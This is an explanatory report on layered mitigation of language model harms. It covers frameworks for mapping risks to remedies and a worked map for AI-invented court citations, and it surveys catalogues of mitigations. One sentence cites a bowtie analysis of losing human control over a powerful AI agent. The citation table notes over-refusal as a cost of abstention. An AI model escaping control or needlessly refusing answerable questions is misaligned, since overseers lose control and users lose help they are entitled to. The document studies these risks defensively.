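# Layered mitigation of language model harms: product design, technical research, policy and operations

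## Why one harm can be addressed in several places

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and many tools that translate, summarise or write text. They may repeat an insult about an ethnic group, reveal a private address, give wrong medical advice or help a fraudster write a convincing email. People can act against such harms at several points. Engineers can change the data or the training, designers can change the product, companies can restrict who uses it, and governments can set rules. No single group controls all these points, so reducing a harm often takes more than one group.

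### How a model becomes a product

In technical terms, a language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, give the standard formula for models that generate text:

p(w) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Here w is a sequence of T items, usually words or pieces of words, and each factor is the probability of the next item given all the items before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that text like the training data becomes likely. The model then writes by drawing one item at a time from these probabilities. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true, fair or safe, so a model trained on abusive or false text will tend to reproduce some of it unless somebody intervenes.

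*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, describes six stages in developing and deploying a model. Developers collect and clean data, then train a base model on it for weeks or months. They refine the model with further training, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. They then combine it with other software to make a system, release the system, and continue to monitor and update it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Developers also add filters that block harmful requests or replies when they build the system.

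The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and the one that puts it into a product or service is the deployer. These are often different companies, as when a retailer builds a customer service chatbot on another firm's model. The developer controls the data, the training and the terms on which others get access. It gives up much of its later control if it makes the model open-weight by publishing the parameters for anyone to download. The deployer decides what the product is for, what the screen shows, and which warnings and extra filters to add. Users choose what to ask and whether to act on the answer. Regulators can require tests or disclosures, forbid certain uses and make companies liable for damage.

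*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a longer chain, from chip makers and cloud providers to online platforms and users. It defines each link by its role, since one company can fill several. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and runs its own chatbot.

In Curl and Rozenshtein's example, a system produces plausible but false medical information and a user relies on it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious about medical claims, and the deployer could have added a warning or a guardrail. A platform that spread the answer could have labelled or filtered it, and the user could have checked it. Each step has a cost, and Curl and Rozenshtein concede that reasonable people will disagree about which was cheapest or most effective. As a starting point, they suggest looking to developers and deployers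 when a system fails unpredictably, and to the user when the user deliberately misuses it.

The actors also differ in what they know and what they can change. A developer can remove an ability from every product at once, but the same ability can be used to write fraudulent emails or honest marketing copy, and the developer cannot know which a future customer will want. A deployer sees how the model is actually used and can target harmful uses more precisely, but may lack the money or motive to monitor closely. These differences are the main practical reason for acting in more than one place.

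### Harm, risk and mitigation

A harm is damage to a person, group or institution, such as discrimination, a false accusation or an injury. A risk is the possibility of a harm, and people judge it by its likelihood and severity. A mitigation is an action that reduces either the likelihood or the severity.

It is easy to reduce an apparent risk without reducing harm. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research and advocacy body at Columbia University, Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang distinguish harms, which are negative effects that have happened, from hazards, which are possible sources of future harm. They argue that when each company works only on the hazards in its own component, the combined effort may leave people no safer. They compare this to the response to Hurricane Katrina. After the levees broke, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood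 control system, but weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The analogy does not show how often this happens with language models, but it is a reason to judge a mitigation by its effects on people as well as by the model's test scores.

A level is a place where people can act on a harm, and four levels cover most of the options. Product design concerns what users see and what the product lets them do. Technical research concerns data, training, filters and the tests that measure them. Operations covers release, access, monitoring and the response when something goes wrong. Public policy consists of law, regulation and the work of public institutions.

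### The framework of 2021

The paper by Weidinger and colleagues is an early and detailed attempt to connect the harms of language models with the places where people can act on them. The researchers, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, did the work between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They describe 21 risks in six areas, from discrimination to environmental damage, and ask what successful mitigation requires.

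They name three requirements: people need to understand where a risk arises and how it relates to other risks, they need to identify suitable mitigations, and someone must have clear responsibility for carrying them out. These requirements depend on each other, because understanding a risk achieves little if nobody has the duty or the power to act on it. The stage at which a risk first arises is only a partial guide to where to address it, since a fix at a later stage can be easier.

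For the second requirement the paper lists seven kinds of mitigation, each with a short illustration. They fit the four levels as follows.

| Kind of mitigation | Illustration from 2021 | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Product design | Interface decisions on digital assistants | Product design |
| Technical research | More robust models | Technical research |
| AI ethics and language processing research | Better benchmarks (standard tests) and datasets for further training | Technical research |
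| Research management | A shift of effort towards particular aspects of language model research | Technical research |
| Operational solutions | Limited release of a model, or funding of particular applications | Operations |
| Social or public policy interventions | Regulatory frameworks and guidelines | Public policy |
| Participatory projects | Better datasets | Across all four |

The fit is not exact, since research management consists of decisions about staff and money and could also go under operations. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a shorter conference version, counts the allocation of research funding as an operational solution and adds the shaping of norms and practices across the field. The list is best read as a set of prompts, and it includes no estimate of how well any of the seven kinds works.

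Participatory projects can work at any level because they are defined by who takes part, while the other kinds are defined by what gets changed. In a participatory dataset, the people described or affected shape the content, labels or rules. They might correct the examples used in training, which is technical work. They could also advise a designer on how an assistant should speak, help a company recognise failures after release, or give a regulator evidence of what counts as an injury in their community.

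On the third requirement, Weidinger and colleagues place much of the responsibility on the organisations that develop language models. Research was moving into products quickly, which left outsiders little time to anticipate problems. Training a model took rare skills and a lot of computing power, and only a few groups had access to the raw models. The same organisation often trained the model and built the application. The conference version adds that some problems, such as those that come from the training data, may be easier to deal with early than in a finished product.

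Part of this argument is out of date. Anyone can now download and study an open-weight model, and many deployers build on models they did not train. But developing a leading system from scratch still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the developer's choices still constrain everyone who builds on its work. That is a good reason to give developers heavy duties, but not to let them decide alone which risks count. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that companies lack independence and often lack the expertise to recognise harm in the settings where it occurs.

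### Local harms and wide ones

Some harms take more actors to address than others. Weidinger and colleagues contrast a harm that a product team can address locally with one that requires action across society.

Their example of a harm with a local remedy is a voice assistant that presents itself as female and submissive, which may lead people to associate the role of assistant with women. In 2019 Hwang and colleagues studied five voice assistants in South Korea and found that all had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. Designers can change this directly because they choose the assistant's name, voice and manner. The 2022 version by Weidinger and colleagues suggests using a non-gendered voice or many different voices.

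Even this case has a technical side. An assistant can introduce a stereotype through its name or self-description, or it can agree with one that a user brings up. A new voice partly addresses the first problem but not the second, which requires changes to the model's responses. One team's effect is also limited, because if all five products on a market sound alike, changing one leaves the general pattern mostly in place.

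Misinformation is the 2021 paper's broad example. Some of it originates in the model, because a likely sentence is not necessarily true. For example, a model trained only on the true statements that Leila owns a car and Max owns a cat may still assign a fairly high probability to the statement that Leila owns a cat. Better data and web access can reduce such errors. But the paper also suggests that a model that is right 99% of the time could be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely on it and be misled when it was wrong. This argument is not backed by an experiment, and it leaves out the many errors that the better model avoids. Still, accuracy alone does not solve the problem of how much people trust the answers.

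The rest of the problem lies outside any one product. False claims also come from other models and from people, and they spread through platforms the model's developer does not run. Whether they do lasting damage depends partly on the state of public debate and on whether people have sources they trust. Weidinger and colleagues therefore call for joint action by policy-makers, civil society and others, as well as changes to the model. Legal rules are difficult to write because, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, "false" and "misleading" are very hard to define consistently and apolitically.

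A company that sells a medical chatbot can do a lot to reduce the chatbot's false medical answers without waiting for a national policy on misinformation, but it cannot by itself determine what the public believes about vaccines.

### Two meanings of "layered"

"Layered" mitigation can mean two things. One is that different actors work at different levels. In the medical case, a regulator could require companies to report dangerous errors, the deployer could add a warning, and the developer could train the model to be more careful.

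Layered mitigation may also mean that one organisation puts several technical safeguards in series inside a single system. For example, one filter checks the user's question, the model's training leads it to decline some requests, and a second filter checks the reply before it appears. A harmful reply reaches the user only if all three safeguards fail. In this sense, each safeguard in the series is a layer, and relying on several is usually called "defence in depth".

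The term "defence in depth" can be confusing because Bengio and colleagues also apply it to societal resilience, the ability of institutions and people to resist, absorb and recover from harms that nobody prevented. That use is reasonable when a measure outside the software company can block the harm, as when a pharmacist checks a dose suggested by a chatbot. Many other outside measures don't block harm directly. For example, a law that lets an injured person claim damages doesn't stop a harmful reply, but it compensates the victim and gives companies a reason to build better safeguards.

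A system can have many layers and still involve action at only one or two levels. A company can install five filters on its own, and if its staff have a mistaken idea of what is harmful, all five may share the mistake. Filters that examine one reply at a time also miss harms that no single reply contains. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a program that writes fantasy stories in which the villains are always male. Each story would pass inspection, because the pattern appears only across many stories. Similarly, a filter on the voice assistant's replies would not change its default voice, which is chosen before the first question arrives.

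## Building a mitigation map for one risk

A mitigation map is a table for one risk that lists the possible mitigations, who can carry out each one, the evidence for it, and its costs and side effects. It helps a team look beyond the remedies it already controls. Weidinger and colleagues call mapping the first step in planning mitigation, but they give no template. Engineers in other fields have worked on similar problems for much longer. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) dates the first formal methods for tracing failures in technical systems to the 1940s.

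Invented case citations make a good example. A lawyer asks an AI tool for earlier court decisions that support a client's argument. The tool produces the name, date and reference of a decision that does not exist, and the lawyer cites it in a court filing. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 fine on two lawyers and their firm over citations that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had stood by the citations after the court questioned them.

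### The procedure

1. State the risk narrowly: whom it harms, by what means and in which setting.
2. Trace the points at which the risk arises.
3. List possible mitigations at every level, for the time before, during and after the event.
4. Name who has the power to carry out each one.
5. Record the evidence, the cost and the side effects.
6. Look for empty cells.
7. Choose, and write down the reasons.

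These steps come from several sources. Weidinger and colleagues supply the points of origin and the advice to list mitigations that different groups can carry out. The division into measures before and after an event comes from the bowtie diagram, an industrial safety tool. The question of who has control is central to systems-theoretic process analysis, another engineering method. The narrow statement of the risk draws most on Risk Cards, a format for documenting the risks of language models. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to record why they made a decision, why they rejected the alternatives and what trade-offs followed.

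The search for empty cells and the combination of all seven steps in one table are both syntheses, so the procedure as a whole lacks the record of use that some of its parts have.

### Stating the risk

"The model gives false information" is too broad a risk to map. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) points out that false statements may pose a high risk when someone asks for political information and a low one when someone is writing fiction. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) similarly says in *Chapter 14 Annex D* that vague hazard descriptions can lead to large and complicated assessments. It recommends describing the setting, such as the location and phase of operation, and giving some indication of scale.

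For the citation example, a usable statement would be: "A client loses time, money or the case because a lawyer at a small firm, using an AI research tool, files a document citing a decision that does not exist." This leaves out real decisions that the tool misdescribes and real decisions that a higher court has since overturned, because they need different remedies. A simple search of a case database will show that an invented decision is missing, but not that a real one has been misdescribed.

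The statement begins with harm to a person. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends this order and criticises the common practice of starting with something a model can do and then imagining how it might cause harm. A team that starts with "the model can write false text" will probably look for remedies in the model. A team that starts with the client's loss has to trace it back through the court, the filing, the lawyer's workload and the tool's answer, and could act at any of these points.

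### Tracing where the risk begins

Weidinger and colleagues identify six points at which the risks of language models arise.

| Point of origin | How a risk arises there | Example of a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data contain abusive, exclusionary or private text, and the model learns to reproduce it | Stereotypes and slurs |
| Robustness | The model gives away private details from its training data | A leaked address |
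| Training objective | The model learns which words tend to occur together, which does not separate true statements from false ones | Bad medical or legal advice |
| Computing cost | Training and running the model use energy | Environmental damage |
| Intentional use | Somebody uses the model for a harmful purpose | Fraud or surveillance |
| Access to applications | Products work better for some groups than for others, or cost too much for some | Greater inequality |

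The categories overlap. A leaked address is a training data problem, because someone should have removed the address from the data, and also a robustness problem, because a better-protected model would not have revealed it. Access also depends partly on the data. If a model works badly in a language, companies will build fewer products for people who speak that language, who then benefit less from the technology.

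Some risks raise the question of whether an application should be built at all. Weidinger and colleagues suggest asking whether a product would cause harm even if it were highly accurate, as certain surveillance tools would. They also warn that addressing a risk at its source can fail to reduce it. For example, if training takes less energy, developers may train larger models and use as much energy as before.

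Invented citations arise mainly because models are trained to produce likely text, and a reference that resembles thousands of real ones is likely whether or not the case exists. The six points of origin mostly concern the model and the decisions around it. They leave out workplace causes, such as a lawyer with an hour until the deadline or a firm with no routine for checking citations. A map for a product in daily use should include these too.

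### Why the remedy may lie elsewhere

Fixing a problem at a later stage can be easier than fixing it where it starts. In an example from Weidinger and colleagues, the training data contains private information. Developers can remove this information, which fixes the problem at its origin. They can also use differential privacy, a family of training methods that limits how much a model can learn from any single record, or restrict who may use the model and for what.

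A later remedy makes sense when someone at that stage can easily recognise the error and stop it. Invented citations meet both conditions. In a hypothetical example, a law firm takes 2,000 citations a year from a tool that invents one in 100. Without checks, 20 invented citations reach the courts. A better model that halves the error rate leaves 10, while a database search that catches 95% of the original 20 leaves one. The firm can buy such a search, but it usually cannot retrain the model.

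Teams often lack control over the origin of a risk, even when it lies inside their own company. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. One developer's team depended on a tool with a security flaw. The team that owned the tool did not prioritize fixing it, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround.

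Early remedies can reach many models at once. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay discusses sexual images shared without the consent of the person shown. If the company that compiles a training dataset removes these images, every model trained on it benefits, and each developer doesn't have to repeat the work. The essay adds that dataset companies may need help from organisations that work with victims, which have more expertise and independence. A map should therefore list both early and later remedies, and the choice between them should wait until the map also shows what each would cost and who would be responsible for it.

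### Bowtie diagrams

A bowtie diagram shows how one event could come about and what could follow from it. The event is in the middle, with its causes spread out on the left and its consequences on the right. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) uses these diagrams for aviation risks, and the CAA's *Introduction to bowtie* defines their parts:

- The hazard is a condition, activity or object that could contribute to an accident.
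- The top event is the moment at which people lose control of the hazard.
- Threats are possible direct causes of the top event.
- Consequences are the harm, loss or damage that may result from it.
- Preventive controls remove a threat or stop it from causing the top event.
- Recovery controls make the consequences less likely or less severe.
- Escalation factors are conditions that can weaken a control or make it fail.

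The CAA's guide *Creating BowTies* describes the top event as undesirable but recoverable. For the law firm, the hazard is legal research with an AI tool, and the top event could be that an invented court decision appears in a draft. The threats include a question that few real decisions address, a failed database search, and a lawyer using a general chatbot instead of a legal tool. The consequences include a ruling that relies on a false authority, wasted work for the other side, and a fine.

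In this diagram, a colleague's check of the draft is a recovery control. If the team instead chooses filing the document as the top event, the same check becomes a preventive control. Either choice is reasonable, but a team that switches between them may count the check twice.

Deciding what counts as a control is harder. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018), a paper on the chemical and process industries, includes a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 preventive and 32 mitigating barriers. It warns that listing so many barriers can persuade managers that an accident is impossible. The paper requires a barrier to be effective, meaning that it can stop the threat completely, independent of the threat and of the other barriers, and auditable. Under this rule, each threat usually has between one and five barriers. An active barrier must also detect a problem,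 decide what to do and act.

Several of the law firm's options fail this test. A link beside a citation is not a complete barrier, because a lawyer still has to open it, notice that the decision is missing and delete the citation. Training lawyers is not a barrier either, although it helps whoever does the checking. Asking the model to confirm its own citation is not an independent check.

AI researchers have begun to use bowties too. Bengio and colleagues include the method in their list of ways to analyse AI risks, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) sketches a bowtie for the loss of human control over a powerful AI agent. Its preventive barriers include red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Johnson and colleagues' rule would exclude red teaming, because it can reveal a weakness but cannot stop an accident by itself. The rule would also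 exclude much other AI safety work, since training often makes a bad output rarer without ruling it out. A sensible compromise is to keep such measures on the map and label each one "reduces" or "blocks".

Bowties work best for harms with a clear central event, such as an invented citation entering a draft. They suit the program whose fantasy villains are always male less well, because no single story marks the loss of control.

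### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, looks for harm in the interactions between people, organisations and machines. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it for complex technical systems, and Rismani and colleagues have adapted it to AI. It has four steps:

1. List the losses that matter to the people involved, the hazards that could lead to them, and the part of the system that the team can influence.
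2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with instructions going down and feedback coming back up.
3. Ask how each instruction or action could be unsafe. It might be missing, wrong, too early, too late, too short or too long.
4. Look for the reasons this could happen, such as missing feedback or a user's mistaken idea of what the tool can do.

A safeguard that relies on a partner telling a junior lawyer to check every citation can fail in several ways. The partner may never give the instruction. The junior may check the format of each reference but not whether the decision exists, may check only after the filing, or may stop after the first ten citations. These failures need different remedies, and a bowtie diagram with a single box for "human review" would hide them.

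Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three systems: a warning tool for blood infections in premature babies, an automated insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. In the hospital case, an audit of the model alone could find acceptable accuracy, yet a baby could still be harmed if a doctor misread the warning or trusted it too much. The diagram also has to show whether the hospital lets doctors ignore the warning, because software they must follow is in effect directing them rather than just informing them. An analyst can trace a misdiagnosis back through the diagram to a gap in the data, a fault in the model, a doctor's misunderstanding or a combination of these, and then to the people who could correct each one.

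The method takes a lot of time. For the insulin pump, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. The results also depend on the analysts' values, because analysts have to decide which losses count and where the system ends. Shared decisions and social influence are hard to represent in a diagram of control and feedback. The cases are good evidence that STPA can be applied to AI. However, Rismani and colleagues do not compare it with a simpler method such as a bowtie, so it is unclear how much more STPA finds.

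### Risk Cards

A Risk Card briefly documents one risk, and people can reuse it for different models and products. It names and describes the risk, cites evidence of harm, and places the risk in existing classifications. It also pairs each group at risk with a type of harm, lists the conditions under which the harm occurs, and gives sample prompts and outputs. Derczynski and colleagues' card for hate speech lists psychological harm to readers, social harm to the group under attack, and legal harm to the publisher if it publishes the text without disavowing it.

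The conditions are the most useful part for a mitigation map, because preventing any one of them prevents the harm. An invented citation can damage the client's case only if the tool produces it, the lawyer keeps it, nobody catches it and the document reaches the court.

Risk Cards have no field for mitigations or for who should carry them out. Their list of people at risk covers model providers, developers, readers, publishers and the people a text describes, but it has gaps. The client in the citation example may fit none of these groups, since the client may never read the document and the invented decision is about someone else. Risk Cards are therefore most helpful for stating the risk, while bowties help to list controls and STPA helps to find out who has control. A small team could borrow these parts without applying all three methods in full.

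### A worked map: invented citations in court

With retrieval, the tool searches a collection of documents and then generates an answer from what it finds. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that retrieval reduces invented content compared with using a model alone, but that its success depends heavily on the quality, coverage and timeliness of the collection. With abstention, the tool gives no citation when it lacks support for one, and tells the user that it found no matching decision.

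The map below covers a small firm that uses a commercial legal research tool. Published databases of mitigations can suggest further rows.

| Mitigation | Level and stage | Who can carry it out | Evidence | Cost and side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a database of decisions | Technical research, before the draft | Maker of the tool | Popchanovska and colleagues report less invented content | Added complexity, slower answers, errors where the database has gaps |
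| Abstention when the search finds nothing | Technical research, before the draft | Maker of the tool | Needs a test that counts both invented decisions and needless refusals | Over-refusal on questions that have an answer |
| Link from each citation to the full decision | Product design, during drafting | Designers at the tool's maker | Makes checking easier, but works only if lawyers open the links | Lawyers may take the link itself as proof |
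| Automatic database search for every citation | Operations, before filing | Law firm or maker of the tool | Tests directly whether the database contains the decision | False alarms for unpublished decisions; no protection against misdescribed ones |
| A second person reads every cited decision | Operations, before filing | Partners at the firm | The firm can plant false citations in practice drafts and count how many the reader finds | Staff time; hurried checks near deadlines |
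| Court rule that lawyers must confirm they have checked | Public policy, before filing | Judges and other court rule-makers | Needs a comparison of filings before and after the rule | The confirmation may become a routine signature |
| Prompt correction to the court, the other side and the client | Operations, after filing | Law firm | Can stop further reliance on the citation, but cannot recover lost time | Damage to the firm's reputation; possible claims from the client |
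| Fines and other sanctions | Public policy, after filing | Judges | *Mata v. Avianca* is an example of their use, but one case cannot measure deterrence | Arrive after the harm; may be severe for people without a lawyer |

The entry on retrieval draws on published research, while most of the others rest on reasoning about how the measure works. The firm could fill some of the gaps in evidence itself. For example, it could give two tools the same 200 research questions, one tool that abstains and one that does not, and count the invented decisions and needless refusals from each.

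Sorting the rows by level and stage reveals several empty cells. No product design measure acts after filing, although the tool could include a button for reporting an invented decision. Technical research is also missing at that stage, but the maker could use those reports to test its next version. No public policy measure acts before the draft, though a court or professional body could publish independent tests of legal tools.

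The map has a more serious gap for people who represent themselves in court. They have no law firm partner to set rules and no second reader to check their filings, so three of the eight rows offer them little. A free public service for looking up citations might help them more than another improvement to a tool for law firms. Some cells can stay empty, since some possible measures will cost more than they are worth.

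The firm should probably start with the automatic search and the second reader, because it controls both. The search can quickly flag decisions that are missing from the database. The reader can investigate those and also notice when a real decision does not support the argument, which is useful even though it falls outside the narrow risk. The firm could then choose a tool with retrieval and source links, which would leave fewer errors to find and make each check faster. It should also plan its correction procedure in advance, given how the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* responded to the court's questions.

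A court would draw a different map, since it cannot rely on every firm to employ a second reader. It can set rules for all firms, though, and might be able to look up the citations in each document as it arrives. Neither map shows who is legally responsible, or whether one measure would weaken another, for instance by making the second reader less careful.

### Who should take part

Weidinger and colleagues expect mapping to work best when people with different skills and resources do it together. They name technical and social researchers, civil society organisations, policy-makers, product designers, affected communities and the wider public. Collaboration helps because these groups notice different problems and have different powers. A developer, for example, cannot commit a court to a new rule.

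The IBM interviews suggest what developers may miss on their own. Each participant completed a bowtie for a risk that their team had tried to reduce. Lee and colleagues also asked them to rank risks and explain the order. The developers prioritized risks to the product's performance, user adoption, legal compliance or business goals, and paid less attention to wider effects such as job losses. Fifteen of the 35 described having limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside their own role. One said "I'm the tech guy" and regarded regulatory matters as someone else's concern.

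Lee and colleagues studied a single company and did not compare these developers with a mixed group, so the case for wider participation still depends partly on argument. That argument is fairly strong when outsiders cannot easily see the harm. Derczynski and colleagues note that people from a stereotyped group know best which stereotypes cause which harms. They also see a conflict of interest when a company assesses its own model, which a standard format can reduce but not remove.

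The Knight First Amendment Institute essay offers four criteria for deciding who should do what, borrowed from the scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. The maker of the legal tool has the technical expertise and the capacity to change the product but is not independent. A court is independent but may know little about retrieval. A client who has lost time or money because of an invented citation knows the consequences firsthand but cannot represent everyone.

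A mapping group can be small. For its bowties, the CAA held workshops of about six to eight people from different parts of the industry, with an experienced facilitator. According to the CAA's *How were the bowtie templates created*, the organisers filled in some threats and consequences beforehand to start the discussion, and the group then completed each main diagram in two or three sessions. For the citation risk, a similar group could include a junior lawyer, a partner, a former client, a designer from the tool's maker and a court clerk. The clerk may know whether the filing system could search for citations automatically, an option the firm might never think of.

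Prepared entries save time, but they can steer the discussion towards what the organisers already believe. Rismani and colleagues suggest choosing several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists of hazards. A firm could do this with little effort by asking the client and the junior lawyer to write their own lists before they see the partner's.

### Does mapping become paperwork?

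A common objection to this exercise is that people will fill in the table, file it and change nothing. Derczynski and colleagues accept that any documentation standard can become a box-ticking exercise that lets companies feel relieved of responsibility, and they state that documenting a risk is not the same as mitigating it. Johnson and colleagues likewise say that updating a bowtie diagram does not reduce the risk, while repairing a barrier or stopping an operation does.

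The pressures Lee and colleagues found at IBM strengthen the objection. Twenty-two of the 35 developers said mitigation increased engineering costs, ten said it competed with business priorities, and nine had put it off for lack of time. A map removes none of these pressures, and making one takes work that could have gone into a remedy. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that manual assessment may be too expensive for small teams and that repeated exposure to harmful text can distress assessors. They hope sharing Risk Cards openly will spread the cost.

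More elaborate forms are unlikely to help. Johnson and colleagues advise against complicated numerical scores for barriers, which take a lot of time and tempt people to manipulate the result. They prefer simple colours for a barrier's condition, together with five questions for regular review meetings:

- Have the threats or working conditions changed?
- Is every barrier working as intended?
- Is it safe to continue?
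- Does anything need strengthening immediately?
- In what order should longer-term repairs happen?

The third question matters most for whether the map has any effect, because its answer can be "stop". A law firm could ask all five questions each month, and again whenever the tool's maker changes the model, since an update can make earlier tests unreliable. Each measure on the map should have a named owner and a rule for what happens when it fails. For example, if the citation search is down on the day of a deadline, the rule could require two people to look up every decision by hand and let a named partner hold back the filing until they finish.

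## Catalogues of mitigations and what they show

A team making a mitigation map can look for options it has missed in the long lists of measures published by researchers, governments and standards bodies. Some lists contain proposals, while others record what organisations did after something went wrong. Surveys add expert opinion about which measures would help. Data on how much a given measure reduces harm is much harder to find.

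### The MIT database

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. They include government guidance, academic papers, the third draft of a European code of practice and a proposed Californian law. The researchers, several of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chose well-known documents rather than searching the whole literature. They put the results in a free public database.

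The researchers considered grouping the measures by the risk each one addresses, or by who carries it out. The scheme that fitted the most entries sorted measures by the stage in an AI system's life and by whether they change the technology or people's behaviour. The researchers tested this scheme on further documents, revised it three times, and ended with four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | Entries | Share | Examples |
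|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Audits, data curation, identity checks on customers, monitoring after release |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk committees, whistleblower protection, rules for pausing a release |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Model documentation, incident reports, appeals for users |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Training on human preferences, filters, protection against theft of the model |
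| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | Avoiding hype, a safety-first culture |

These shares describe what the documents mention. Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency does not necessarily reflect a measure's importance or how many organisations use it, and they did not assess effectiveness or cost. Testing and auditing has 127 entries, while model alignment, which covers training a model to follow human values and intentions, has nine, but these counts don't show that auditing is more useful.

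How finely each document divides its advice also affects the count. The same recommendation can add one entry if a document states it in a single sentence, or ten if the document splits it into ten small steps. Two of the 13 documents, one from the US government and one from the British government, supply 373 entries, or 45% of the total.

Some of the labels are too broad to act on. All 13 documents recommend "risk management", but they use the term for different things. An earlier version of the study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), gives examples ranging from systems-theoretic process analysis to new checks when buying AI products. It warns that an organisation could do almost any of these and claim to be managing risk. A row on a map should therefore name the action, such as "test the tool on 200 legal questions before buying it".

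The database is also most useful to companies that develop or deploy the most capable models, because the 13 documents mostly address them. The documents have less for regulators, buyers, users and affected communities. Saeri and colleagues also left out measures for particular sectors, so the database offers less advice to a hospital or law firm than to the company that supplies its model. Product design has no category of its own, although labels on AI-generated content and channels for user complaints appear under other headings.

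For anyone matching mitigations to risks, the biggest gap is that many entries do not name the risk they are meant to reduce. A company worried about misinformation needs different measures from one worried that its model could help build weapons. Saeri and colleagues call linking mitigations to risks a critical next step. Seven of the 13 documents already make such links explicitly and two imply them. But the researchers' extraction form recorded only an identifier, a name and a description for each measure, so a team may have to go back to the original document to find out what a measure is for.

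The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since released the AI Risk Navigator, a prototype that connects its data on risks, incidents, laws and mitigations. The initiative advises users of these resources to keep lists of actions separate from evidence that the actions work.

### What organisations did after incidents

Popchanovska and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction. They wanted to know what people had actually done when AI systems failed, so they gathered 9,705 news articles from three public databases of AI incidents. The language model GPT-5-mini extracted the responses that each article mentioned, and it found some in about 6,900 of them. It then proposed ways to group the responses. The researchers compared these groups with MIT's taxonomy and added four categories for responses that did not fit:

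- **Corrective and restrictive actions:** withdrawing a system, removing a feature, or limiting where people can use it.
- **Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions:** lawsuits, prosecutions, court orders, government investigations and fines.
- **Financial, economic and market controls:** compensation, taxes, licence payments and bans on buying a product.
- **Avoidance and denial:** rejecting responsibility, or refusing a request to remove content.

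Two of their cases illustrate such responses. Air Canada suspended its chatbot after an error that led to only $482 in refunds, plus legal costs. In Texas, a lawyer who filed invented citations had to pay $2,000 and attend a course on generative AI.

GPT-5-mini assigned 23,994 labels, with up to five per article. About 40% of them (9,629) belonged to subcategories that MIT's taxonomy lacked. Popchanovska and colleagues describe this as a 67% expansion, but that figure is the ratio of these labels to the 14,365 in existing subcategories. The number of subcategories rose by 39%, from 23 to 32.

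Either way, a large share of real responses fell outside a taxonomy based on proposals. This is partly because many of MIT's entries are precautions, while news articles usually describe the aftermath. But the result also suggests that a team relying only on the proposals could overlook courts, compensation and switching a product off.

Denial appears in a list of mitigations, although Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that it limits a company's liability rather than reducing the harm. It therefore doesn't belong among the remedies on a map, but it is still worth recording as a sign that the actor named in a row may refuse to act.

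News reports are a weak source for judging how well a response worked. Journalists rarely hear about failures that a safeguard prevented, and they often depend on the company's own account of its response. The "mitigations" extracted from one article, about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app, include the removal of more than 50 channels. They also include an apology and a statement that thousands of people would be working around the clock, neither of which shows that children saw fewer disturbing videos. This case also has little to do with language models, because the databases cover all kinds of AI.

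Using a language model to read the articles adds another source of error. Saeri and colleagues had tried this with earlier models, which sometimes missed mitigations, merged several into one or invented them, so they decided to have people do the extraction. Popchanovska and colleagues checked 300 labelled texts by hand and adjusted their instructions until they were satisfied, but they give no error rate. They also found that different instructions changed each category's share by only 1% to 3%, which is evidence of consistency, although a model can make the same mistake every time.

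*When AI Fails, What Works?* does not answer the question in its title. Answering it would require following the organisations after each response and counting how often similar failures happened again.

### Catalogues that link risks to actions

Some of MIT's source documents start with a risk and then suggest what to do about it. The largest of these, with 203 of the 831 entries, is the Generative AI Profile in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The profile, which is voluntary, defines 12 risks and suggests actions under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

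The second risk on the list is confabulation, NIST's term for what many people call hallucination. It covers the invented citations in the law firm example. In shortened form, NIST describes it as follows:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | False content, stated confidently, that may mislead users |
| Related failures | Answers that depart from the prompt or contradict an earlier statement |
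| Cause | The model imitates statistical patterns in its training data |
| Where it matters most | Long answers to open-ended questions, and subjects that require context or expertise |
| Route to harm | People believe the content and then act on it or pass it on |
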